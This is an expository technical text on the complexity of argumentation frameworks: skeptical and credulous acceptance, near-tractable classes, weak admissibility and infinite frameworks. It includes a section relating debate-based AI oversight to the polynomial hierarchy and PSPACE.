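| Restriction on the framework | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|
| None | Π_2 P-complete |
| No odd cycles | coNP-complete |
| Bipartite: two conflict-free groups contain all the arguments | In P |
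| Symmetric: every attack is mutual | In P |
| No even cycles | In P |
| No cycles | In P |

A framework without even cycles has only one preferred extension, the grounded extension, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. In a symmetric framework, every conflict-free set defends itself, so the preferred extensions are the maximal conflict-free sets. An argument belongs to all of them if it does not attack itself and every argument that attacks it also attacks itself.

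Dunne's *Computational Properties of Argument Systems Satisfying Graph-theoretic Constraints* gives the method for bipartite frameworks, whose arguments form two groups, M and N. Only arguments in N can attack members of M, and only members of M can defend them. The algorithm starts with all of M and repeatedly deletes arguments that the remaining set cannot defend. The final set is admissible and contains every credulously accepted argument in M. The algorithm then does the same for N. Bipartite frameworks have no odd cycles, so they are coherent, and an argument is skeptically accepted exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted.

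These restrictions are narrow. Dunne proves that skeptical acceptance is Π_2^P-complete even for frameworks whose arguments can be split into three conflict-free groups. It also remains as hard as in the general case when each argument has a bounded number of attacks to and from it, or when the framework can be drawn without attacks crossing.

### Hardness close to the easy cases

A framework just outside an easy class might still be nearly as easy to solve. Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation*, proposed extending algorithms for easy classes to other frameworks, with a running time that grows with the framework's distance from the class. This distance is the smallest number of arguments that must be deleted to put the framework in the class.

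Dvořák and Dunne explain an algorithm for frameworks that are close to having no cycles. Suppose that deleting k arguments breaks every cycle. Each of these k arguments can be in an extension, outside it and attacked by one of its members, or outside it and not attacked by any of them. The algorithm tries all 3^k combinations and works out the status of the other arguments for each. For k = 10, there are 59,049 combinations, however large the framework is.

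For bipartite and symmetric frameworks, the approach fails even at small distances. Ordyniak and Szeider had already found that acceptance becomes hard for the first level of the polynomial hierarchy at distance one from either class. In *Exploring Σ_2^P/Π_2^P-hardness for Argumentation Problems with fixed distance to tractable classes*, Dvořák (2012) strengthened this by proving that skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is Π_2^P-complete even for frameworks one argument away from bipartite and for frameworks two arguments away from symmetric.

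Framework A is two deletions away from bipartite. The argument b has to go because it attacks itself, and even without b, the arguments x, x′, c₂, f and c₁ form a closed loop of five attacks if one ignores their direction. Dvořák's construction reduces the distance to one. It requires a formula in which no clause mixes negated and unnegated variables, and formula A qualifies. Two blockers replace b:

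- b₁ attacks c₁ and y′.
- b₂ attacks c₂ and y.

Argument f attacks both blockers, neither of which attacks itself, and each clause argument attacks its literals back. No admissible set contains a blocker or a clause argument. A set containing c₁ would need f to defend it against b₁, but c₁ attacks f. The same holds for c₂ and b₂. A set containing either blocker would need c₁ or c₂ to attack f, but no admissible set contains either of them. The blockers therefore have the same effect as b, and f is skeptically accepted exactly when the quantified formula is true. After deleting f, every remaining attack is between {x, y, c₂, b₁} and {x′, y′, c₁, b₂}, so the framework is bipartite.

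A single argument can make such a difference because the algorithm for bipartite frameworks checks each argument separately. Accepting f requires one set of compatible arguments that defends it against all the clause arguments. Dunne shows that deciding whether even two given arguments occur together in a preferred extension is NP-complete for bipartite frameworks. Defender faces the same obstacle in framework B once Challenger has named {x′}.

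For the symmetric case, Dvořák uses a single blocker that does not attack itself. He makes every attack mutual except those involving f or the blocker, so deleting these two arguments leaves a symmetric framework. He does not claim that two is the smallest distance at which the problem is this hard. For bipartite frameworks, the problem is in P at distance zero, so one is the smallest distance at which it can be this hard unless the hierarchy collapses.

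Another measure, treewidth, captures how closely a graph resembles a tree. For frameworks with n arguments and treewidth k, *QBF as an Alternative to Courcelle's Theorem* (2018) gives running times of 2^O(k)·n for credulous acceptance and 2^(2^O(k))·n for skeptical acceptance, where O(k) means at most a constant times k. If that constant were 1 and k were 5, the factor multiplying n would be 32 for credulous acceptance and about four billion for skeptical acceptance. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that skeptical acceptance must take that much longer.

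Both measures can be too large to help in practice. *Tractable Abstract Argumentation via Backdoor-Treewidth* (Dvořák, Hecher and colleagues, 2022) reports that both are high in many applications. It combines the two into a new measure that never exceeds the smaller one, and proves that the standard acceptance problems can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed value of the new measure.

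## How the number of debate moves sets the level of the hierarchy

The acceptance game has two moves because skeptical acceptance has two quantifiers, and the same construction works for questions that have nothing to do with argumentation. Irving and colleagues consider a question q, a polynomial-time judge H, and two debaters: Alice, who wants the judge to say yes, and Bob, who wants a no. They list what debates of increasing length can decide under optimal play:

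| Moves | The answer is yes when | Class | Counterpart in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP = Σ_1 P | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ_2 P | Games of two rounds |
| n, the same for all questions | ∃x₁ ∀x₂ … H(q, x₁, …, x_n) = 1 | Σ_n P | Games of n rounds |
| Polynomially many in the length of q | the same, with more quantifiers for longer questions | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

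With no moves, the judge reads only the question. This corresponds to supervised learning, where people label examples and a model learns to reproduce the labels. A large enough model can match whatever procedure produced the labels, but it can outperform that procedure only by averaging out unsystematic errors.

In a one-move debate, Alice supplies a certificate x and the judge checks it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that the judge approves, so the model may find an x that the judge could never have found. The judge still has to recognise a good x without help.

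In a two-move debate, Bob reads x and tries to refute it. Suppose the judge in the vacation debate can rank any two destinations. If Alice names one and a better one exists, Bob names the better one and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best destination. The judge compares one pair, whereas a judge working alone through 1,000 destinations would need 999 comparisons.

A third move lets Alice answer Bob's objection. Irving and colleagues describe the levels in terms of flaws, where an answer may have a flaw that the judge can't see, the report of that flaw may also be flawed, and so on. Each further level takes one more move.

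The rows with a fixed number of moves restate the definition of the polynomial hierarchy, so they need no proof. Only the last row, which equates debates of polynomial length with PSPACE, states a theorem.

### Who opens, and what counts as a move

Every formula in the table begins with "there exists" because Alice speaks first. If Bob speaks first, the first quantifier is "for all", and a debate of k moves decides problems in Π_k P. Skeptical acceptance is a two-move debate of this kind because Challenger, who denies the claim, speaks first. The opposite question, whether some preferred extension leaves the argument out, fits the table. Challenger then argues for yes, and with the same two moves the question is in Σ_2 P.

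If Defender had to speak first, the same game would no longer decide skeptical acceptance. In framework A, no single T answers every S, so Defender would lose even though f is skeptically accepted. Changing the judge's rules is unlikely to help, since a two-move debate opened by Defender would put a Π_2 P-complete problem in Σ_2 P and collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. Adding a third move does help, because Defender can open with an empty message and the game then continues as before. In a debate of polynomial length, one more move does not change the complexity class, so the class is the same whoever opens.

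Two messages in a row by the same debater count as one move. "There is an x and there is a y" means the same as "there is a pair (x, y)", so Alice can send both strings at once. Williams (2010) uses this rule in *Alternation-Trading Proofs, Linear Programming, and Lower Bounds* to shorten long chains of quantifiers. If Challenger names the members of S one at a time and Defender has no turn in between, that still counts as one move.

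A message's length doesn't affect the level of the hierarchy as long as it stays polynomial. A 200-bit transcript can be two 100-bit messages, which is a two-move debate, or 200 one-bit messages from alternating speakers, which lets each debater react to the other about a hundred times.

Messages that the judge never reads do not expand what a debate can decide. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves this for debates in which the speakers alternate one bit at a time. If the judge ignores both bits of an exchange, the honest debater can choose an arbitrary bit for the opponent, work out a reply in private, and go straight to the next exchange.

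Papers on debate count rounds differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count one message from each side as a round, so k rounds are 2k moves. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), both debaters also send a message in each round, but neither sees the other's until the round ends. They can still take turns if one of them sends an empty message in each round. A two-move debate then takes two rounds, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count it as one.

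### Why polynomially many moves give PSPACE

The theorem behind the last row predates the idea of AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in *Alternation* (1981) that computation with alternating quantifiers in polynomial time solves exactly the problems that ordinary computation solves in polynomial memory. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues find in that work the idea of provers with unlimited computing power who try to convince a polynomial-time verifier.

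One direction of the equivalence can be proved by searching the tree of possible debates one line at a time. In a debate of 50 moves with 20 bits each, the search stores two things for each move on the current line: the message it is trying, and one bit for whether the debater making that move has found a winning message yet. The search may run the judge 2^1000 times, but it needs only 1,050 bits of memory plus whatever the judge's algorithm uses.

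This search is a recursion of polynomial depth, which Irving and colleagues mention as another definition of PSPACE. They associate it with amplification, a training proposal in which a person answers a question by splitting it into subquestions for an AI system. Debate can need less depth than amplification. For example, a debate can find the best of 1,024 destinations in two moves, while a recursion that splits the list in half and compares the best from each half has ten levels.

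We still have to show that every problem solvable in polynomial memory has a debate of polynomial length. A program that uses s bits of memory can be in at most 2^s different states, if we count as memory everything that can change while it runs, including its position in its code. If it ran for more than 2^s steps, it would return to an earlier state and loop forever, so a program that always stops does so within 2^s steps. We can assume that it has a single final state for yes and stays there once it arrives. Alice then claims that the program, started on q, is in the yes state after 2^s steps.

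The judge can't run 2^s steps, so the debaters use the midpoint challenge. Alice names the program's state halfway through, and Bob picks the half he wants to dispute. They do the same with that half, and after s halvings the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check.

If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real midpoint every time, so both halves are true whichever one Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can keep picking a false half until the judge finds a false step.

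Write R(C, D, t) for "the program gets from state C to state D in t steps". Each halving applies the rule

R(C, D, 2t) = ∃M ∀(E, F) ∈ {(C, M), (M, D)} R(E, F, t).

The "for all" lets Bob choose which half to dispute, so the debate only has to follow that half. Replacing it with "R(C, M, t) and R(M, D, t)" would double the length of the formula at every halving, giving 2^s copies of R after s halvings. The whole debate has 2s moves, with Alice sending s bits per move and Bob sending one.

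Irving and colleagues think debaters can use the same method for ordinary arguments. When an argument seems to need a long sequence of steps, the debaters can start with the conclusion of its first half and then choose which half to discuss.

### Counting primes by halves

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about the number of primes in a range. Suppose the question is how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. There are six, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, but Alice says seven. She has to split every disputed count between the two halves of its range:

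| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is not and declares Bob the winner. The judge's only other task was to check that each pair of counts added up to the count above it.

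Alice could have put the extra prime in the lower half instead, by claiming five primes from 0 to 7 and two from 8 to 15. Bob would then have disputed the lower half. Her two counts must add up to seven and the true counts add up to six, so at least one of hers is always wrong. If she had said six at the start and split the counts correctly, Bob could not have disputed either count successfully.

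Doubling the range adds one halving. For numbers of up to 100 bits, the debate needs 100 halvings, while the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. The debate shortens the judge's work, but Bob still has to know which count is wrong.

Debaters can use the same debate to count any collection whose members the judge can recognise one at a time. Irving and colleagues describe the class of such counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, but nobody has proved this.

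The method can fail when a simulation includes random noise. Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the result is extremely improbable. For example, she could claim that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. Bob can dispute any toss, but the judge will find that heads was possible. Fixing the random numbers as part of the question makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem still holds. Irving and colleagues doubt, however, that practical systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially if the simulated environment is chaotic. They leave open how to design a natural debate for random processes.

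### Fewer moves, longer messages

Alice can name more than one state at a time. If she lists 1,023 intermediate states, she divides the computation into 1,024 segments, and Bob picks one. A computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, takes 40 challenges if each message names one state. With 1,023 states in each message, it takes four, because the disputed segment shrinks to 2^30, 2^20, 2^10 and finally one step.

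| States in each of Alice's messages | Challenges by Bob | Moves | States Alice lists in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 31 | 8 | 16 | 248 |
| 1,023 | 4 | 8 | 4,092 |
| 1,048,575 | 2 | 4 | 2,097,150 |
| about 1.1 trillion | 1 | 2 | about 1.1 trillion |

Only Alice's messages get longer. Bob sends 40 bits in every version because he picks one of 1,024 segments four times, and each pick takes ten bits.

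Williams calls the general rule the Speedup Lemma. One side lists states and the other picks a segment, which divides the length of the remaining computation by the number of segments. The judge can take over before the disputed segment shrinks to one step. If each message lists 1,023 states, splitting the computation into 1,024 segments, three challenges reduce the computation of 2^40 steps to 1,024 steps, which the judge can run.

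The debaters can save more moves by taking turns at listing states, a trick that Williams uses in the form of a rule about quantifiers. When Bob disputes a segment, he can use the same message to give the state where it really ends and list the intermediate states that lead there. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's list. Because the program is deterministic, only one of the two end states can be right, so the honest debater can always defend a correct list or find an error in the opponent's. Each challenge after the first adds one move instead of two, so four challenges take five moves instead of eight, and 40 halvings take 41 instead of 80.

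Adding moves in this way requires no unproven assumption, as *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Simulating Proof Systems with Quantum and Randomized Verifiers* (2020) notes for speedup rules in general. Complexity theorists have used this technique to prove limits on ordinary algorithms. Suppose a program could decide in n^c steps, with very little memory, whether a formula of length n has a satisfying assignment. Replacing a debater with that program removes one move and raises the running time from t to about t^c. Removing both moves of a two-move debate gives an ordinary computation of about t^(c²) steps.

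The Speedup Lemma turns this computation back into a two-move debate. If the computation has n steps, one debater lists about √n states, and the judge runs one segment of about √n steps. The new debate, which the other side can open, takes about t^(c²/2) steps, which is faster than the original debate if c² is less than 2. But a theorem that Williams quotes shows that not all two-move debates can be sped up this way, so no such program exists for any c below √2. Lipton and Viglas proved this result in 1999. Williams reports that longer chains of the same two steps had raised the bound to about 1.801.

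### Why a fixed number of moves probably falls short of PSPACE

With a fixed number of moves, the midpoint challenge needs messages that are too long. A program with 1,000 bits of memory may run for 2^1000 steps. To settle its result in four challenges, Alice would have to list about 2^250 (roughly 10^75) states in each message.

If her messages must have polynomial length, the number of steps the debate can cover is the number of segments raised to the power of the number of challenges. For a fixed number of challenges, this is still polynomial, so the judge could run the whole computation without debaters. A few midpoint challenges can therefore reduce the judge's work, but they can't let the judge solve a problem it couldn't solve alone.

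Some other kind of debate with a fixed number of moves might decide every problem in PSPACE, and nobody has proved otherwise. One reason to doubt it is that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true, with no limit on the number of alternations, is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. If a debate of, say, seven moves could decide this problem, all of PSPACE would lie in Σ_7 P. Since PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy would collapse to level seven.

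Many results in complexity theory are conditional, as Kabanets (2017) points out in *Lecture 7*. The claim that one more move always adds power is also conditional, because if the hierarchy collapses to level k, no fixed number of moves beyond k lets the judge decide anything new. Nobody has even proved that P differs from PSPACE, so polynomial-time algorithms might be able to decide, without any debaters, everything that the longest debates in the table can.

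If the hierarchy collapsed to P, debates with a fixed number of moves would add nothing to what the judge could decide alone, but debates with polynomially many moves still might. Suppose that P = NP and that each use of the fast algorithm to remove a quantifier squares the running time. A judge who needed t steps then needs t² after one removal, t⁴ after two and t^1024 after ten, which is useless in practice but still polynomial. But if a question of length n has n quantifiers, removing them all gives an exponent of 2^n, and the running time is no longer polynomial.

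### Evidence from random oracles

Some evidence that the levels differ comes from an artificial setting in which the judge can look up entries in an enormous table of random bits, called a random oracle. Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015), in *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, proved that in this setting, with probability 1, every level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below it, so each additional move lets debates decide more problems.

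The proof translates debates into circuits. "There exists a message" becomes a large OR over all the messages a debater could send, and "for all messages" becomes a large AND. A debate with a fixed number of moves therefore corresponds to a circuit that has a fixed number of alternating layers of ORs and ANDs and takes entries in the table as inputs. For each depth d, Rossman and colleagues construct a function that a small formula with d layers computes exactly. Circuits with d − 1 layers agree with this function on barely more than half of all inputs, unless they are enormous.

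Cai and Babai had already shown separately in the 1980s that PSPACE is larger than the whole hierarchy when both have access to a random oracle. Their proofs relied on parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Circuits of fixed depth compute parity little better than chance unless they are extremely large. A debate of polynomial length can determine the parity of an exponentially long stretch of the table by repeatedly halving it, as in the debate about primes, except that Alice gives a parity for each half instead of a count.

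*Separations with Immunity Relative to a Random Oracle in Computational Complexity* (2026) strengthens both results. For PSPACE, it proves that with a random oracle there is a problem with infinitely many yes-instances that debates with a fixed number of moves almost entirely miss. Any such debate that never accepts a no-instance accepts only finitely many of the yes-instances.

Evidence of this kind calls for caution, because a separation that holds for almost every random oracle can fail when there is no oracle. Interactive proofs, in which a single prover tries to convince a judge who can toss coins, are an example. By another theorem in the same paper, coNP with a random oracle contains problems that no interactive proof can decide. But interactive proofs can decide every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of coNP, when there is no oracle.

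### From the theorem to human judges

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any practical learning algorithm to solve every problem in PSPACE. They still take the results as a reason to hope that a system trained by debate would be limited by its models' capacity and by how well people can train them, rather than by what the judge can check unaided.

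By the theorem, each problem in PSPACE has a judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer. The judges in the examples above apply simple rules, such as checking one step of a known program or testing whether one number is prime. Irving and colleagues suggest debating questions such as whether to interview a job applicant, and a person judging that question has no such rule to apply.

Human debates also have a length limit, and some questions will need more moves than it allows. Irving and colleagues propose that a debater should then be able to win by admitting ignorance and justifying it. Suppose a 100-move debate is about a board game that the losing side can make last more than 100 moves. Alice says 100 moves are too few to settle who wins. The debaters then play the game, with Alice trying to delay and Bob trying to finish. If Bob wins within the limit, he has refuted her. Otherwise,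 Alice has shown that the result depends on lines of play too long for the debate.

In this example, the outcome is informative only if both players are good enough. The theorem goes further and assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) considers this assumption too strong.

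## Argumentation problems with fewer and with more alternations

Longer debates can reach higher levels of the hierarchy. Disputes within an argumentation framework can also be very long, since every counter-attack may itself be attacked, but length alone does not make an acceptance problem hard. A dispute over whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension can take nearly as many moves as the framework has arguments, but the problem is still in P.

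### Long exchanges over single arguments

The grounded extension grows in stages from the arguments that have no attackers. In its game, players name single arguments instead of sets. Defender asserts an argument a, Challenger names an attacker of a, Defender names an attacker of that attacker, and so on. A player with no attacker to name loses, and Challenger wins if play never ends.

Defender can force a win exactly when a is in the grounded extension. Suppose a enters at the fifth stage. Whichever attacker of a Challenger names, Defender can reply with an argument that attacks it and entered by the fourth stage. Defender's next reply entered by the third stage, and eventually Defender names an argument without attackers. If a is not in the grounded extension, some attacker of a has no attacker in the extension, since otherwise the extension would defend a. Challenger names that attacker,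 so any reply by Defender is again outside the extension, and Challenger can continue this way forever.

As a formula, this game has a long row of quantifiers: for every attacker b of a there is an attacker c of b such that for every attacker d of c, and so on. But an algorithm can work out the winner from the end backwards. Take seven arguments. Argument b attacks a, and both c and d attack b. Argument e attacks c, f attacks d, and g attacks f. The algorithm labels an argument "in" once all its attackers are "out", and "out" once some attacker is "in":

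1. e and g are in, because nothing attacks them.
2. c and f are out.
3. d is in, because its only attacker is f.
4. b is out, and so a is in.

The players can also use the labels to choose their moves. After Challenger names b, Defender loses by naming c, because Challenger answers with e. Defender wins by naming d, because Challenger can only name f, and Defender then names g. Arguments on a cycle may never get a label. In the Nixon diamond, for example, a and b attack each other, and the players could keep naming them forever.

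Each pass through the attacks labels at least one more argument or ends the procedure, so n arguments need at most n passes. The number of lines of play can be much larger. Suppose a framework has 101 layers of two arguments each, and each argument attacks both arguments in the layer below. A game that starts at an argument in the bottom layer has 2^100 lines of play, but the procedure labels at most 202 arguments. One label per argument is enough because the rest of the game depends only on the argument just named.

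Under preferred semantics, earlier moves also matter, because Defender's arguments must all belong to one conflict-free set. In framework B, for example, y and y′ conflict, and a judge who remembered only the last argument would miss this. The players in the acceptance game therefore name whole sets. Because there are exponentially many sets, a game with two such moves can be harder to analyse than one with thousands of moves that each name a single argument.

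Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's *Alternation* shows that alternation in polynomial time gives PSPACE, but alternation in logarithmic memory gives only P. Logarithmic memory means c·log₂ n bits for some fixed c, so a game played within it has at most n^c positions, which an algorithm can label in polynomial time.

Such games can decide every problem in P. Suppose Alice claims that one memory cell has a certain content at the end of a polynomial-time computation. That content depends on only a few cells one step earlier, so Alice states what those cells contained, and Bob disputes one of her statements. They repeat this back to the first step, where the judge compares Alice's claim with the input. As in the midpoint challenge, if Alice's claim is false, at least one of her statements supporting it is always false too, and Bob can dispute that one. The debate can last as long as the computation,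 but the judge only has to remember one cell, one step and one claimed content.

Dvořák and Dunne show that grounded acceptance is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P reduces to it by a translation that uses only logarithmic memory. They start from rules such as "x", "if x and y, then z" and "if y and z, then x", and ask whether z follows. Each rule becomes an argument. For each letter, there is also an argument that the letter has not been derived. This argument attacks itself and every rule that needs the letter. Each rule attacks the argument that its conclusion has not been derived, and the argument that z has not been derived also attacks an argument for z.

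In this example, the first rule enters the grounded extension and defeats the argument that x has not been derived. No rule yields y, so the second rule stays blocked and z does not enter. If the rule "if x, then y" is added, the arguments enter one after another until z does. Dvořák and Dunne associate logarithmic memory with efficient parallel algorithms, and P-complete problems probably have no such algorithms. An algorithm may therefore have to work through a long exchange stage by stage, but it still finishes in polynomial time.

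### Arguments that are hard to check

So far the judge has had a list of all arguments and attacks. In assumption-based argumentation, the input is instead assumptions and rules of inference. Each assumption has a contrary, and a set of assumptions attacks any assumption whose contrary follows from the set by these rules.

Default logic, which deals with rules that allow exceptions, fits this pattern. The Nixon diamond has two such rules. A Quaker is a pacifist unless something shows otherwise, and a Republican is not a pacifist unless something shows otherwise. The first rule rests on the assumption that nothing shows Nixon is not a pacifist, and the second on the assumption that nothing shows he is. From each assumption one can derive the contrary of the other, so the two attack each other.

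A judge can see these two attacks immediately, but in general, deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises in propositional logic is coNP-complete. Premises with 60 variables have 2^60 truth assignments, about 10^18, and the conclusion must hold in every one that makes the premises true. A polynomial-time judge may therefore be unable to tell whether one set attacks another, even with both sets written out.

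A third move makes up for this. Challenger names S as before. Defender names T and states what does and does not follow from the two sets. To prove that a conclusion does not follow, Defender can give a truth assignment that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If Defender claims that a conclusion does follow, Challenger can use the third move to refute the claim with such an assignment. The judge only has to evaluate formulas under the given assignments.

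Skeptical acceptance now has the form "for all, there exists, for all", which puts it in Π_3 P. Dvořák and Dunne report that Dimopoulos, Nebel and Toni proved it Π_3 P-complete for default logic.

Dvořák and Dunne use a hardness proof for credulous acceptance to show how the extra quantifier comes from the logic. To encode "there is y such that for all z, Φ holds", they add one rule that derives y unless something shows otherwise, and another that does the same for not-y. They give z no rule. An admissible set can settle y but not z, so Φ follows from it only if Φ is true for both values of z. For instance, "(y or z) and (y or not z)" follows from y but not from not-y. The complexity of credulous acceptance thus rises from NP to Σ_2 P.

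| How the framework is given | What the judge has to check | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of arguments and attacks | Attacks on a list | NP-complete | Π_2 P-complete |
| Logic programs | Derivations, in P | NP-complete | Π_2 P-complete |
| Default logic | Derivations, coNP-complete | Σ_2 P-complete | Π_3 P-complete |
| Abstract dialectical frameworks | Formulas with undecided variables | Σ_2 P-complete | Π_3 P-complete |
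| Autoepistemic logic | Derivations, coNP-complete, and all attacking sets | Σ_3 P-complete | Π_4 P-complete |

Autoepistemic logic, which models reasoning about one's own beliefs, reaches the fourth level because some assumptions can follow from others. Only sets that contain every assumption they imply count. Checking that a set is admissible requires considering every such set that attacks it, which adds another quantifier.

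In abstract dialectical frameworks, each statement has a formula in place of attackers, and there are no derivations. The formula determines whether to accept the statement, based on the other statements. When some of those are undecided, the judge has to check whether the formula keeps the same value however those are decided, which is again a coNP question.

If each link between statements is known to be an attack or a support, the extra level disappears and skeptical acceptance is Π_2^P-complete again, because the judge needs to test only two cases. If the formula is false when all undecided supporters are true and all undecided attackers are false, it is false in every case. If it is true when all undecided supporters are false and all undecided attackers are true, it is true in every case.

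### Acceptance that depends on what remains

The other way to add alternations keeps the explicit list of attacks and changes the definition of a defensible set. Under Dung's definition, an argument that attacks itself can still block others. If s attacks both itself and b, and no other argument attacks either of them, then b is in no admissible set, even though s itself can never be accepted.

Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht proposed weak admissibility in 2020 to limit this effect. The reduct of a set E is the framework that remains after deleting E and everything E attacks. E is weakly admissible if it is conflict-free and no attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of the reduct. This definition is recursive, but the recursion ends because each non-empty set leaves a smaller framework.

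Now let b also attack a third argument, c. To test {c}, unfold the definition twice:

1. Argument b attacks c. Deleting c leaves s and b, so {c} fails if b belongs to a weakly admissible set of this remainder.
2. In the remainder, s attacks b. Deleting b leaves only s, which attacks itself and so belongs to no conflict-free set. Hence {b} is weakly admissible in the remainder.

So {c} is not weakly admissible, but {b} is, because deleting b and c from the full framework again leaves only s. If s did not attack itself, {s} would pass in the second step, so {b} would fail and {c} would pass.

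It may seem odd that {c} can pass without containing s, the only argument that could defend it against b. Dvořák, Ulbricht and Woltran (2022) concede in *Recursion in Abstract Argumentation is Hard* that a similar example may look somewhat counter-intuitive.

An older proposal, cogency, is stricter. A set E is cogent if no other set E′ beats it, where E′ beats E if E′ is admissible in the framework restricted to the two sets and E is not. When s does not attack itself, {b} beats {c}. *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa* (Bodanza, 2025) proves the relation stated in its title. Checking cogency takes only one quantifier, "for all E′", because comparing two given sets takes polynomial time. Ignoring self-attackers therefore does not require recursion. But cogency does not ignore longer self-defeating loops. If three arguments attack one another in a ring and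 one of them also attacks a fourth, the set containing only the fourth is weakly admissible but not cogent.

Weak admissibility can also be described as a game. One player names a conflict-free set E. The other names a conflict-free set that attacks E, using only arguments from the reduct. The first player then names a conflict-free set that attacks this one, using only the arguments left after another deletion, and so on. A player who cannot name such a set loses. Every move removes at least one argument, so a framework of n arguments allows at most n moves.

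Dvořák and colleagues' algorithm searches this game one line of play at a time and stores, at each level, the current framework and the set it is testing. This takes about 2n² bits for n arguments, so the problem is in PSPACE.

### Why weak admissibility reaches PSPACE

Dvořák and colleagues prove hardness with a reduction that they first published in 2021. It turns a formula with any number of alternating quantifiers into a framework in which the players set the variables in order. For formula A from above, "for all x there is y: (x or y) and (not x or not y)", the framework has ten arguments:

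- The literals x and x′ attack each other, and both attack f, the argument that the formula is true.
- The literals y and y′ attack each other, and both attack x and x′.
- As before, x and y attack c₁, and x′ and y′ attack c₂. The clause arguments c₁ and c₂ now attack y and y′ instead of f.
- Three guards keep the moves in order. Both y and y′ attack p₁, both x and x′ attack p₂, and f attacks p₃. In turn, p₁ attacks c₁, c₂ and p₂, while p₂ attacks y, y′ and p₃, and p₃ attacks x and x′.

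Defender opens with {f}. Challenger must attack f, and does so by choosing a value for x. Defender must then attack that literal, which requires choosing a value for y. Challenger can now win only by naming a clause that is still false. For formula B, "(x or y) and (x or not y)", x attacks c₂ in place of x′.

| Formula | Challenger sets x | Defender sets y | Attackers left | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
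| A | true: {x} | false: {y′} | none | Defender |
| A | true: {x} | true: {y} | c₂ | Challenger |
| A | false: {x′} | true: {y} | none | Defender |
| B | false: {x′} | true: {y} | c₂ | Challenger |
| B | false: {x′} | false: {y′} | c₁ | Challenger |

So {f} is weakly admissible in the framework for formula A but not in the one for formula B.

Without the guards, Challenger could cheat in formula A by naming {x, c₂}. This set attacks y and y′, so Challenger would be declaring the second clause false before Defender had chosen a value for y. The guard p₁ prevents this. Once y and y′ are gone, nothing attacks p₁, and p₁ attacks c₂, so Defender names {p₁} and wins. Dvořák and colleagues prove that the guards rule out every such shortcut. After f and p₃ are gone, the only sets that can be weakly admissible are the empty set and the two sets that each contain one literal of the outermost variable.

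The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of variables. When a player names {x}, the deletion removes x′, p₂ and every clause that x makes true, leaving exactly the framework for the shorter formula in which x is true. Each move therefore removes one quantifier. The set {x} is weakly admissible exactly when neither {y} nor {y′} is weakly admissible in the remaining framework, and this negation turns "there exists" into "for all" at every level.

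A formula with n variables and m clauses gives 3n + m + 2 arguments, so the translation runs in polynomial time. If the formula is true, {f} is the only non-empty weakly admissible set, and otherwise there is none. A weakly preferred extension is a weakly admissible set that is not contained in a larger one. The argument f is therefore in all of these extensions or in none, so credulous and skeptical acceptance of f give the same answer. Both acceptance problems are PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether a given set is weakly admissible. With ordinary admissibility, credulous acceptance is NP-complete, skeptical acceptance is Π_2 P-complete, and checking a given set is in P.

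As with ordinary skeptical acceptance, restricting the framework can make the problems easier. If every attack is mutual, the weakly admissible sets are the conflict-free sets, and the acceptance problems can be solved with logarithmic memory. Dvořák and colleagues also give an algorithm that checks whether a set is a weakly preferred extension. Its running time is exponential only in the size of the largest group of arguments that are all connected to each other, in both directions, by chains of attacks, and is otherwise polynomial.

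### Infinite frameworks

When a framework is infinite, a move can name an infinite set, so the polynomial hierarchy no longer applies and researchers count quantifiers over infinite sets instead. The class Σ¹₁ allows one "there exists" over such sets, followed by any quantifiers over numbers, and Π¹₁ starts with "for all" instead. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) lists credulous acceptance under admissible sets as Σ¹₁-complete for infinite frameworks whose attacks an algorithm can decide. Grounded acceptance, which is in P for finite frameworks, is Π¹₁-complete. If each argument has finitely many attackers and an algorithm can list them, grounded acceptance becomes much easier, though still as hard as deciding whether a program halts. Every argument in the grounded extension then enters at some finite stage, so a search will eventually find it, but no search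 can always confirm that an argument stays out.

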